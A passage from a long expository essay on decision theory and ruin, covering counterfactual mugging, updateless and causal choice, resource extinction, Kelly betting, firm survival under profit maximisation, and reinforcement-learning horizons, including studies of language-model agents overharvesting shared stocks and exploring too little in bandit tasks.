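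This gives the answers that Everitt and colleagues wanted in both problems, but it's hard to state as a general theory. To evaluate a choice it won't make, the agent has to suppose that a fixed procedure gives a different output from the one it actually gives. That is like asking what else would be true if 7 × 8 were 57. Barnett discusses this as the problem of counterlogicals. Everitt and colleagues wrote that updateless decision theory and a forerunner of FDT had so far "eluded explicit formalization".

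Barnett prefers to keep CDT's account of causes and apply it to policies. On this view, an agent's policy can cause predictions as well as acts, and the agent must not condition on some of its observations. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that it is an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances. An agent that decides afresh after every observation, like the government with the inflation problem, can't credibly promise anything it would later want to go back on.

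### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) is a harder test. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

| Policy | After heads | After tails | Expected value before the toss |
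|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

CDT recommends refusing, because paying causes only the loss of $100. This time EDT agrees, because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would not be evidence of anything good. Updateless decision theory recommends paying. FDT's account of what to suppose doesn't by itself determine whether to pay. If the agent first updates on tails and then asks what its procedure should do, its calculation no longer includes the $10,000. The agent pays only if it also chooses a whole policy from its point of view before the toss.

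A resolute agent might also pay, but only if it had planned to. The updateless agent had no plan, since it had never heard of the game. It pays because it would have planned to if it had known about the game beforehand.

The obvious objection to paying is that the agent now knows it can only lose, because it will never receive the $10,000, the predictor won't come back, and nobody will reward it later for having paid. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on LessWrong, questions the assumption behind paying that it is rational to act on whatever dispositions one would wish to have. A person can be glad to be someone who pays and still regard the payment as a mistake. Similarly, in the toxin puzzle, it may be useful to be able to form an intention that one has no reason to carry out.

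In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky replies that "Rational agents should WIN." If someone who takes both boxes envies the person who took one, they envy only a choice they could have made themselves. On this view, a theory of rationality shouldn't leave people wishing they had chosen irrationally.

The reply works better for Newcomb's problem than for the mugging. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave richer than people who take both. In the mugging, once the coin has landed tails, people who refuse are $100 richer than people who pay. Payers come out ahead only if one also counts those whose coin landed heads, and the two camps disagree about whether to count them. Repetition would settle the question in practice. If the predictor returned every week, someone who always paid would average $4,950 a visit, and even an agent that decides week by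 week would want to be known as a payer if the predictor judged it by its record.

Some people doubt that the theories are rivals. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the dispute to a semantic disagreement about what the project of decision theory is. CDT may be a theory of the best act in a given situation, and FDT a theory of the best rule to be governed by. That would explain why each side finds the other's arguments beside the point, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should hand over the $100.

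Updateless choice also has drawbacks that this example doesn't show. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value according to fixed starting beliefs, but argues that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs. Suppose an agent begins by giving a 1% chance to a world in which a predictor pays it $1 million if it would burn $100 in every other world. By those beliefs, a policy of burning the money is worth 0.01 × $1 million − 0.99 × $100, or $9,901. The agent will therefore burn the $100 even if it later finds conclusive proof that it lives in one of the other worlds.

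The essay also raises a coordination problem. Two updateless agents who have to divide $100 might each adopt a policy of refusing anything less than $60, hoping the other will give way. If neither changes its policy in response to what it learns about the other, both get nothing.

### Could the agent be inside the prediction?

If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent in Newcomb's problem might wonder whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half, CDT recommends taking one box. Doing so would cause the predictor to put $1 million in the box if the agent is the simulation, and would lose $1,000 if the agent is real. On average, taking one box is better by $499,500.

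Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea can go. They can reproduce the 75% accurate predictor with a coin toss. After heads, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and uses the simulated choice as its prediction. A thirder, who counts every occasion on which the choice comes up, assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box is then better by 1/3 × $1 million − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667 per choice. The agent makes 1.5 choices per run on average, counting simulated ones, so the advantage per run is $499,000, which equals the difference between the two policies' expected payoffs of $750,000 and $251,000. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation and also takes one box.

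The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent only after heads, and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying gains $10,000 if the agent is simulated and loses $100 if it is real, for an average gain of $4,950, so a causal agent pays. The argument assumes that the simulation cares about what the real agent receives, because a simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing by paying.

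Many predictions don't involve simulating anyone's mind, so Cooper and colleagues allow other parts of the world to depend on the agent's policy in almost any way. In their example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as having cooperated only if she stays silent both times.

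| | Theodora silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

The numbers are Dorothea's payoffs. The twins think alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *p*, she believes that Theodora will stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. This is the same result as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6, although neither twin actually simulates the other. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven of her, six simulated in her sister's two decisions and one real. If she does, CDT endorses the best available policy, which is to stay silent with probability 0.88 and is worth about 2.19.

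The policies that CDT endorses here are its equilibria, as they were for forgetful agents. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with suitable beliefs about which part of the situation the agent might be in, CDT endorses every ex ante optimal policy as long as the rest of the world responds smoothly (differentiably) to the agent's policy. These beliefs give more weight to being a part of the world that responds more strongly to small changes in the policy. The result extends Piccione and Rubinstein's result for the absent-minded driver, whose two exits depend on his policy in the simplest possible way.

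The method permits the best policy but doesn't single it out, because CDT also endorses always testifying, which is worth 2.08 to Dorothea, and staying silent with probability 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy. The same weakness appeared in the case of the forgetful agent choosing between A and B.

One can also fairly ask why Dorothea should believe she is probably inside her sister's head. Many sets of beliefs satisfy the theorem, and they all lead CDT to endorse the same policies. So the beliefs look more like a way to get the right answer than a discovery about where Dorothea is. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.

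### When a small change makes all the difference

The method fails if the world responds abruptly. In Cooper and colleagues' example, somebody gives the agent a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if there was any chance at all that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

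CDT doesn't endorse that policy. Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, and drinking it would gain 1. If it is inside the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink the wine whether or not it is poisoned. Drinking is therefore better on balance. This holds whatever the agent believes about where it is, as long as it gives some weight to being the real agent, treats the real agent's choice as its own, and gives no weight to situations that can't arise.

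This problem doesn't arise if the chance of poison rises gradually with the agent's chance of drinking. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent once and poisons the wine only if the simulation drinks. An agent that drinks with probability *p* has an expected payoff of *p* − 101*p*², which is highest when *p* is 1/202. At that probability, a causal agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated expects the same payoff from drinking as from abstaining, so it has no reason to change its policy. With the abrupt predictor, going from no chance of drinking to a tiny one makes poison certain, but an agent that evaluates each act with its policy held fixed ignores that jump.

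Another requirement, besides smoothness, is that the parts of the world that depend on the agent's policy randomise independently each time they act. Theodora's choice on the first occasion must not affect the chance that she makes the same choice on the second.

### Before what?

The ex ante optimal policy can depend on how early the agent chooses it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal agent that chooses a policy at any time after birth can't influence the prediction, so even its ex ante optimal policy is to take both boxes. It would favour taking one box only from an imaginary standpoint before birth, from which it could choose its own genes.

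Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by using EDT's ex ante value, which treats the agent's policy as evidence about the prediction whether or not the policy can cause the prediction. Their theorem therefore reconciles CDT's choice of acts with EDT's evaluation of policies, but it doesn't show that a causal agent would have chosen the same policy at every earlier moment.

*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, another LessWrong essay, argues that nobody needs a new decision theory because the answer depends on timing. In its view, standard theory recommends one box if the question comes before the prediction and both boxes if it comes afterwards, and the original problem doesn't specify which question is meant. This argument fits the inflation case well, because a government can still adopt a rule before people form their expectations. It is less helpful to someone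 already standing in front of the boxes, who wants to know whether the earlier answer should still guide them.

For updateless agents, the question of timing is which of their past beliefs to use. Suppose that at 8:00 an agent believes the coin in the mugging is fair. At 9:00 it learns that the coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses, and at 10:00 the predictor tosses it. By the agent's beliefs at 8:00, paying is worth $4,950. By its beliefs at 9:30, paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, or −$89.90. Both times are before the toss, so telling the agent to follow the ex ante optimal policy doesn't tell it whether to pay.

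## Does an agent that maximises its payoff survive?

Most of the agents discussed so far could choose badly and still make further choices. The operator could restore a worn machine, and people who took both boxes usually still left with $1,000. Other choices lead to ruin, a state from which the agent cannot recover or continue, such as bankruptcy or a fishery with no fish. Whether an agent that maximises its payoff survives depends on what it maximises, though economists have often argued that competition leaves only the agents that maximise their payoffs.

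Suppose a harvester owns a stock of 100 fish. After each harvest the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100. If the harvester takes half, it gets 50 fish and the stock returns to 100 before the next round. Over ten rounds, the best policy is to take half nine times and everything in the last round, for a total of 550. A myopic harvester takes all 100 fish in the first round and gets nothing afterwards.

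If there is no last round, a harvester with a discount factor below one half will also take everything, because it values two fish in the next round less than one fish now. This is the same threshold as for the machine.

Few animals multiply that fast. Suppose a herd of whales is worth $100 million and grows by at most 3% a year, while money in the bank earns 5%. An owner who harvests only the growth receives at most $3 million a year for ever, while one who kills every whale and banks the proceeds receives $5 million. An interest rate of 5% corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.95, so this owner looks patient and would have kept the machine in good condition. Killing the whales is still more profitable, because they grow more slowly than the money.

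Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that extinction can be the most profitable policy even for a sole owner, if the discount rate is far enough above the species' maximum growth rate and killing the last animals is still profitable. The second condition can protect species such as whales, because the last few are usually expensive to find. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, found that a similar result in another model depended on special assumptions about harvesting technology. Under a more standard assumption, even a species that grows very slowly should not become extinct.

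Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the size of the stock. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser considered an owner whose benefits do not rise in proportion to the harvest. For that owner, an interest rate above the growth potential of the species makes extinction optimal only if the stock starts out small. Cropper (1988) added, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, that if a species needs some minimum population to survive, extinction is optimal for a small enough stock at any discount rate. The simplest example is a population already below the minimum, which will disappear whether or not anyone harvests it.

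### A search engine that erodes the web

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) applies the economics of fisheries to search engines that answer questions directly from web pages. The extraction rate, *e*, is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visitor there. Publishers depend on visits for income. As *e* rises, they produce less new material and switch to material that goes out of date quickly. Beyond a certain rate, they also start to block the engine. The best publishers block it first, because blocking costs every publisher the same but they can earn the most from subscriptions and licences.

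If *N* is the amount of usable material, *K* its upper limit, *n*(*e*) the rate of renewal and *λ*(*e*) the rate of decay, then

change in *N* = *n*(*e*) × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*) − *λ*(*e*) × *N*

Extraction lowers *n* and raises *λ*. As long as *n* is larger, the web settles at a stable size of *K* × (1 − *λ*/*n*). The two rates are equal at a threshold, *e**, and above it the material shrinks to nothing. In Peyronnet's worked example, publishers begin to block the engine at a rate of 0.70, and the threshold is about 0.738. The example gives these long-run results:

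| Engine | Extraction rate | Material left, as a share of the limit | Engine's long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every visitor on | 0 | 92% | 0 |
| Far-sighted | 0.54 | 63% | 0.168 |
| Myopic | 0.70 | 33% | 0.117 |
| At the threshold | 0.738 | 0% | 0 |

The myopic engine maximises the quality of its answers at each moment, given the material that exists. It stops at a rate of 0.70 because a higher rate would immediately drive away the best publishers. The web survives only because 0.70 happens to be below the threshold, which the engine doesn't take into account. If publishers turned their revenue into new material a little over half as efficiently (0.7 instead of 1.2 in the model's units), the threshold would fall to 0.67. The engine would still choose 0.70 and would slowly destroy the source of its material. Peyronnet proves that a myopic engine must cause a collapse if the threshold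 is below the rate at which publishers start to block, and that otherwise it may or may not cause one.

Competition makes matters worse even when every engine is far-sighted, because an engine that extracts less gives up earnings itself but shares the benefit with the others. In the example, two engines settle on a rate of 0.615 and fifty on 0.724. The web survives however many engines there are, but their combined earnings fall towards zero as the number grows. Myopic engines do more damage. With seven or more, each does best by extracting everything, whatever the others do.

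At any given moment, users in the model prefer more direct answers, so an engine that adjusted its rate of direct answers based on measured satisfaction would keep raising it past the threshold.

The far-sighted engine stays below the threshold partly because Peyronnet defines its goal as maximising its average payoff over an endless future, so anything it gains while the web is shrinking adds nothing to that average. An engine that discounted future payoffs would value those gains and might deplete the web as the owner depleted the whales. The model's numbers are also illustrations, not estimates. Peyronnet cites a finding that Google's AI summaries cut daily traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%, which supports the assumption that direct answers divert visitors but does not show where the threshold lies.

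### Language models that share a stock

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested language models on GovSim, a game from earlier work by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues that has almost the same rules as the fish example. Five agents share a stock of 100. The stock doubles after each harvest, to a maximum of 100, and collapses for good if it falls below 5. In each round, every agent privately names the amount it will take. Yuan and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest and removed the original game's discussions between rounds.

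Over 12 rounds, the group could harvest 650 by taking half the stock eleven times and then all of it. The results depended heavily on how the prompt told the agents to reason:

| Instruction | Average rounds survived | Average total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 3.2 | 155 |
| Predict the other agents and respond | 3.9 | 207 |
| Work out a division of the stock from the shared situation | 10.2 | 400 |

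Many of the failures were not due to short-sightedness. Under the simplest instruction, agents reasoned that a stock cut in half would grow back, so they asked for half of it. That is right for a sole owner, but two agents who each take half leave nothing. Agents that predicted what others would do expected them to take a lot, and tried to harvest first. In a similar test, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses two benchmarks to separate such failures from impatience. One is a planner who manages the whole resource, which shows whether sustained use is possible. The other is open access without cooperation, calculated for users who give different weights to later use.

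Yuan and colleagues also ran the game for 120 rounds. When the story was about fishing, agents with the best instruction kept the stock full until close to the end and then used it up, which is the right policy when the last round is known. The same rules gave worse results in other stories. Half the runs about a shared pasture had ended by round 12, and half of those about factories polluting a river had ended by round 28. In a typical collapse, the agents correctly divided the sustainable half of the stock every round until one round when they divided the whole stock.

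If each round carried a 2.4% chance of a fatal slip, about half the runs would fail by round 28, as they did, and only about 5% would last 120 rounds. An agent can therefore have the right policy, carry it out more than 97% of the time and still almost certainly be ruined. The model was fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger systems may slip much less often, but any constant chance of a fatal slip eventually leads to ruin.

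Some rules leave more room for recovery. In the resource game from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a round in which every player overharvests empties the stock permanently. If the stock starts a round full and half the players hold back, it grows back to 62.5% of its limit, and it can recover further if everyone then holds back.

### Betting everything on a good coin

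The fish stock was predictable, so a sole owner who wanted to keep it could. An agent that faces repeated gambles can be ruined even if it accepts only favourable bets.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A bettor may stake any part of their wealth on heads, and either doubles the stake or loses it. Betting everything multiplies wealth by 1.2 on average. To have anything left after ten rounds, however, the bettor must win all ten, which has a probability of 0.6%. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. A bettor who stakes a fraction *f* each time has a growth rate of

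0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest at *f* = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2% a round. Above about 39%, the growth rate is negative, even though every single bet is favourable. These are the results for someone who starts with $1:

| | Bet everything | Bet 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth after 10 rounds | $6.19 | $1.48 |
| Median wealth after 10 rounds | $0 | $1.22 |
| Average wealth after 100 rounds | $83 million | $50 |
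| Median wealth after 100 rounds | $0 | $7.49 |

Looking ahead does not change what either bettor does, so the best policy here still consists of the best acts. Take someone who values every extra dollar equally. With *n* rounds left, they can expect to multiply their wealth by 1.2ⁿ. Staking a fraction *f* now gives them (1 + 0.2*f*) × 1.2ⁿ⁻¹ times their present wealth on average, which is highest when *f* is 1. They therefore bet everything in each round, whether they choose bet by bet or compare all policies beforehand.

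Now suppose a bettor values the logarithm of their wealth, so that every doubling is equally welcome. With *n* rounds left, wealth *w* is worth ln *w* + 0.0201*n* to them. The second term is the same whatever they stake now, so they can ignore it. They will stake 20% whether they consider only the next toss or plan a hundred tosses ahead. Because they can be myopic and still follow the policy with the fastest long-run growth, they differ from the previous bettor in their objective rather than their foresight.

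If there is no last round, the bettor who values money linearly faces the same problem as Eve with the apple. Stopping after *n* rounds is worth 1.2ⁿ, so playing one more round always looks better, but a bettor who never stops will certainly lose everything.

Foresight does help this bettor if their winnings are capped. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people $25 and half an hour to bet on a 60% coin, with winnings capped at $250. More than a quarter of them went bust. In a version with 300 tosses, a bettor who only wants to maximise their average payout should start by staking much less than the Kelly bet of $5. There is nothing to gain above $250, so protecting the money matters more than growing it quickly. The best policy earns about $247 on average, compared with about $238 for Kelly betting.

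### One trajectory or many?

The physicist Ole Peters draws a broader conclusion from such gambles in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). In the standard example, a person's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails, the same percentages as in the earlier market model. Someone who starts with $100 and plays 100 times ends with $13,150 on average. The median result is 52 cents, and about 86% of players lose money.

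A quantity is ergodic if its average across many parallel copies of a process equals its long-run average along one trajectory. A teaching handout from Fight Finance calculates that, in this game, the percentage change in wealth across many players averages +5% a round, while one player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run. Peters argues that a person lives through only one trajectory, so they should maximise the growth rate of their wealth rather than the average across imaginary copies. This means maximising the expected change in the logarithm of wealth if gains and losses are proportional to wealth, or expected money if they are fixed sums. On this account, caution about risk follows from how wealth changes, so economists do not need to explain it as a psychological preference.

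The argument does not rule out every way of playing. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth on each toss gains about 0.6% a round. Three people who staked everything and split the total equally after every round would gain about 1.6% a round, because their good and bad luck would partly cancel out.

Expected-utility theorists reply that none of this requires a new theory. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic utility function in 1738, and anyone with that function will refuse to stake everything on Peters's coin. When gambles are proportional to wealth, logarithmic utility and Peters's approach recommend the same bets. The two theories disagree about a person who values money linearly. That person may understand that they will probably end up with pennies, and play anyway for the tiny chance of a fortune. Most people would find that choice absurd, but their objection is to how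 the person values money. The process being non-ergodic does not show that the person has made a mistake.

Peters's argument is more convincing as a warning about forecasts. The average of $13,150 is far from the typical result, so it is a very poor guide to what any one player will end up with.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades against treating growth as the right goal for everyone. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a paper from the 1970s, concedes the mathematical result that the growth-maximiser will end up ahead of someone with other tastes, "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays increases. But ending up ahead nearly every time does not make a strategy better for a person who cares about the size of gains and losses, including the rare ones. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing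 the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, rejects the belief that the growth strategy must maximise, or nearly maximise, everyone's expected utility in a long enough series.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) discusses three investors whom Samuelson described in letters. They can hold cash or a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. The last two columns below give the guaranteed multiple of wealth that each investor would consider as good as one round.

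| Investor | Utility of wealth *w* | Preferred share in stock | Value of preferred share | Value of half in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | √*w* | 100% | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Dick | ln *w* | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Harriet | −1/*w* | 22% | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Dick maximises growth. If Harriet copied him, her wealth would typically grow by 25% a round, but by her own standards she would be no better off than if she had kept everything in cash. The disadvantage of copying him grows with the number of rounds. Ten rounds at her preferred share are worth 2.87 times her starting wealth to her, while the same number at Dick's share are worth only her starting wealth.

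According to Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, the dispute depends on what people care about. The growth strategy comes close to the best one for people who care about the rate of growth they achieve, but it need not for people who care about their final wealth in the same way however long the game lasts. So the mathematics of long sequences cannot determine which goal to have.

Ziemba accepts Samuelson's points but still recommends Kelly betting, often with smaller stakes. In one set of 1,000 simulations, each investor started with $1,000 and made 700 bets that returned an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. With full Kelly stakes, the median result was $17,269, but 13% of investors failed to make a profit, and the unluckiest was left with $18. With half the stakes, the median was $8,043, and under 5% failed to make a profit. Without borrowing, a Kelly bettor whose money is infinitely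 divisible can never reach zero, but losing 98% may be ruin in practice. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the growth strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead when investments are risky, as many business ventures are.

### The firm that is certain to fail

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as profit-maximisers because the market eliminates the others. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested the argument with a model and reached the opposite conclusion. The model works as follows:

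1. A firm starts with a cash reserve, and its earnings vary randomly around a positive average.
2. The owner can pay out cash as dividends at any time, but cannot put it back.
3. The firm fails, permanently, as soon as the reserve reaches zero.
4. A profit-maximising owner chooses the policy with the highest expected total of discounted dividends.

An extra dollar in the reserve helps protect the firm from failure, but each one adds less protection as the reserve grows. At some level, *b**, an extra dollar in the firm is worth exactly a dollar to the owner. The best policy is to pay out nothing while the reserve is below *b** and to pay out any excess over *b** immediately.

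The reserve therefore never stays above *b**, and a long enough run of losses can always wipe it out. Each time the reserve returns to *b**, there is some chance that such a run will follow. Given unlimited time, one eventually will, so the firm fails with probability one, and the average time to failure is finite.

An owner who pays a steady dividend smaller than the firm's average earnings lets the reserve grow without limit. If average earnings are *m* a year, the dividend is *w*, the variance of yearly earnings is *s* and the initial reserve is *y*, the firm's chance of surviving for ever is

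1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

For example, take a firm that earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and starts with $10 million. With a discount rate of 5%, the policies compare like this:

| Policy | Expected value of dividends | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise discounted dividends | $21.6 million | 0% |
| Pay $0.9 million a year | $15.2 million | 39% |
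| Pay $0.5 million a year | $9.6 million | 92% |
| Pay nothing | $0 | 99% |

Certain failure need not be quick. The same profit-maximising firm would last for very different times at different discount rates:

| Discount rate | Reserve kept (*b**) | Average time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15.2 million | about 4,000 years |
| 5% | $8.4 million | about 120 years |
| 20% | $3.6 million | about 6 years |

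The owner could also give the firm a chance of lasting for ever at almost no cost, by following the profit-maximising policy for 100 years and then switching to a small steady dividend. At a discount rate of 5%, this change lowers the firm's initial value by less than $0.14 million, because dividends a century away add almost nothing to it. For the same reason, the owner gains almost nothing from the firm's survival.

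The owner in this model looks infinitely far ahead and chooses the best complete policy. If the owner can also choose how risky the business is, they cautiously pick the activity with the highest average earnings relative to variance when the reserve is nearly empty. When the reserve is at *b**, they pick the activity with the highest average earnings, regardless of variance.

Dutta and Radner show that firms that do not maximise profits can still attract investors, if firms differ enough in how productive they are. A very productive firm can pay investors the market return and have money left over, which the owner can use to build up reserves. Some firms of this kind survive for ever. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms did not maximise profits, even if new profit-maximisers keep entering the market.

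The conclusion depends on failure being final. A small reserve would be less dangerous for a firm that could raise new money cheaply after a run of losses. The conclusion also applies only to firms. Their owners have already received the dividends and may have done very well even if the firm fails.

### Who survives in a market?

Lawrence Blume and David Easley instead count a trader as surviving if the trader's share of the market does not shrink to zero. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), all traders invest the same fraction of their wealth but spread it differently among assets. A trader with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, who in effect places Kelly bets, comes to dominate the market. Traders with equally correct beliefs but other attitudes to risk can fail to survive.

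The result changes in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), where traders also choose how much to save. If they can trade on every possible event and the economy's total resources are bounded, survival depends on the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of their beliefs, a measure of how wrong those beliefs are. It does not depend on their attitude to risk. Traders for whom this difference is lower than it is for somebody else eventually vanish.

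For example, suppose one trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and knows that a coin is fair. Another has a factor of 0.96 and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 55% of the time. Their scores are −0.051 and −0.046, so the mistaken trader survives and the accurate one disappears. The mistaken trader's extra saving more than makes up for its bad bets. When people cannot trade on every event, traders with wrong beliefs can outlast even equally patient traders with accurate beliefs.

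These results are compatible with Dutta and Radner's because the two concern different kinds of survival. An owner who takes dividends out of a doomed firm and invests them elsewhere may keep a large share of the market's wealth. But neither set of results supports the general claim that markets select for profit maximisation. Selection may favour fast growth, large reserves or patience, depending on what can drive agents out of the market.

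### Three causes of ruin

An agent can be ruined because its horizon is short, it discounts the future, or it is indifferent to risk, and each cause has a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What would change the choice | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | The harvester who takes all 100 fish | Counting one more round | Comparing whole policies by their first payoff |
| Discounting | The owner who kills the whales | A lower discount rate | Looking further ahead |
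| Indifference to risk | The bettor who stakes everything | Valuing extra money less as wealth grows | Looking further ahead or discounting less |

A short horizon can be easy to correct. A harvester who looks just two rounds ahead compares 100 fish now with 50 now and 100 in the next round. They take half, and if they plan this way every round, they never empty the stock. A longer horizon would not save the whales, because their owner has already considered the whole future. In Dutta and Radner's model, a lower discount rate only postpones the firm's failure, which happens eventually at every rate above zero.

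Valuing money linearly does not always lead to ruin. Suppose the harvester can use a cheaper method that earns an extra 20 in a round but has a 10% chance of killing all the remaining fish. Over ten rounds without discounting, a harvester who plans ahead and cares only about the average total will use it only in the last three, because before then the expected loss of later harvests is more than 20. Betting on the coin is different because each win increases everything the bettor can earn later in the same proportion, so the possible gains always outweigh the risk of losing everything.

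Discounting can again lead a payoff-maximising harvester to risk losing the stock. If there is no last round, a harvester with a discount factor above 0.8 will always use the safe method. One with a factor of 0.7 will leave half the fish to breed but use the cheaper method every time, so the stock will last ten rounds on average.

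## How far ahead should an artificial agent be built to optimise?

The owner of the whales already had a discount rate, but an artificial agent's designer has to choose its horizon. In reinforcement learning, the designer does this through the discount factor, the length of training episodes and the way the agent receives its rewards.

With a discount factor *d*, the weights on all the steps of an infinite run add up to 1/(1 − *d*). A factor of 0.9 therefore gives the whole run as much weight as ten undiscounted steps, and a factor of 0.99 gives it as much as a hundred.

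An episode is one training run, after which the environment resets, so the agent cannot learn from anything that would have happened later. Suppose a designer trains an agent to operate the machine in one-round episodes that always begin with the machine in good condition. Running it hard earns 3 and running it gently earns 2, so the agent learns to run it hard even with a discount factor of 1. With ten-round episodes, the agent would learn to run the machine gently until the last round.

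The designer can reward each step or score only the whole trajectory. A single reward of 21 after round ten ranks policies exactly as ten separate payoffs totalling 21 would, but it makes it harder for the agent to work out which acts produced the reward.

### How an early act gets credit for a late result

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of acts directly. After a run, the basic method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

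the sum over all steps *t* of ∇log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × (*G*ₜ − *b*)

Here *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability the policy gave the act it took, and ∇log *π* is the direction of change that makes that act more likely. *G*ₜ is the discounted total of payoffs from step *t* onwards. The baseline *b* is a typical value of that total. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less erratic.

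Suppose an untrained operator chooses by coin toss in each round of a two-round machine problem. Its total averages 4, so the baseline for the first act is 4.

| First act | Second act | Total | Credit to the first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Hard | 5 | +1 |
| Gentle | Gentle | 4 | 0 |
| Hard | Hard | 4 | 0 |
| Hard | Gentle | 3 | −1 |

The first run makes the agent more likely to choose gentle running in round one, although gentle running had the lower immediate payoff, and the last run makes it less likely to choose hard running. With a discount factor of 0, the first act's credit would depend only on its own payoff of 2 or 3, so every run would push the agent towards hard running.

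In the middle two runs, the second act hides the effect of the first, and longer runs contain more acts that can do this. With *T* rounds of coin tosses, choosing gentle running in round one still adds 1 to the total, but the other acts make the total vary with a standard deviation of ½√(*T* − 1), which is 1.5 for ten rounds and about 16 for a thousand. To detect the first act's effect at two standard errors, the agent needs about 4(*T* − 1) runs, or 36 for ten rounds and about 4,000 for a thousand.

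Discounting reduces this noise. With a factor of 0.9, about 17 runs are enough however long the task is, because distant acts hardly count. A designer may therefore choose a low factor so that the agent needs fewer runs to learn, even if distant results matter as much as immediate ones. But if the factor is below one half, the agent will learn the wrong policy for the machine.

Another remedy is to replace the actual later payoffs with a learned estimate of the next state's value, as in the Bellman equations. This removes the noise from later acts, but it gives early acts the wrong credit if the estimate is inaccurate.

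### Agents that stop looking

A language model can work as an agent if a program repeatedly shows it the history so far and carries out the act it writes. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could from a set of buttons, each with its own unknown average payoff.

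With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the larger two tried between six and seven. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45% of them. The models tried few new buttons after the first ten presses and mostly repeated whichever had given the best rewards so far. The smallest model also tended to copy whatever act appeared most often in its history, even if that act gave poor rewards.

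A greedy agent in this task gives up information it could have used in later presses. Pressing a button does not lower that button's later payoffs, as running the machine hard does. Schmied and colleagues found that the largest model often chose greedily even when it had correctly worked out what a better method would choose. They had it write out and apply a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the score of rarely tried buttons. The model identified the algorithm's choice correctly 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

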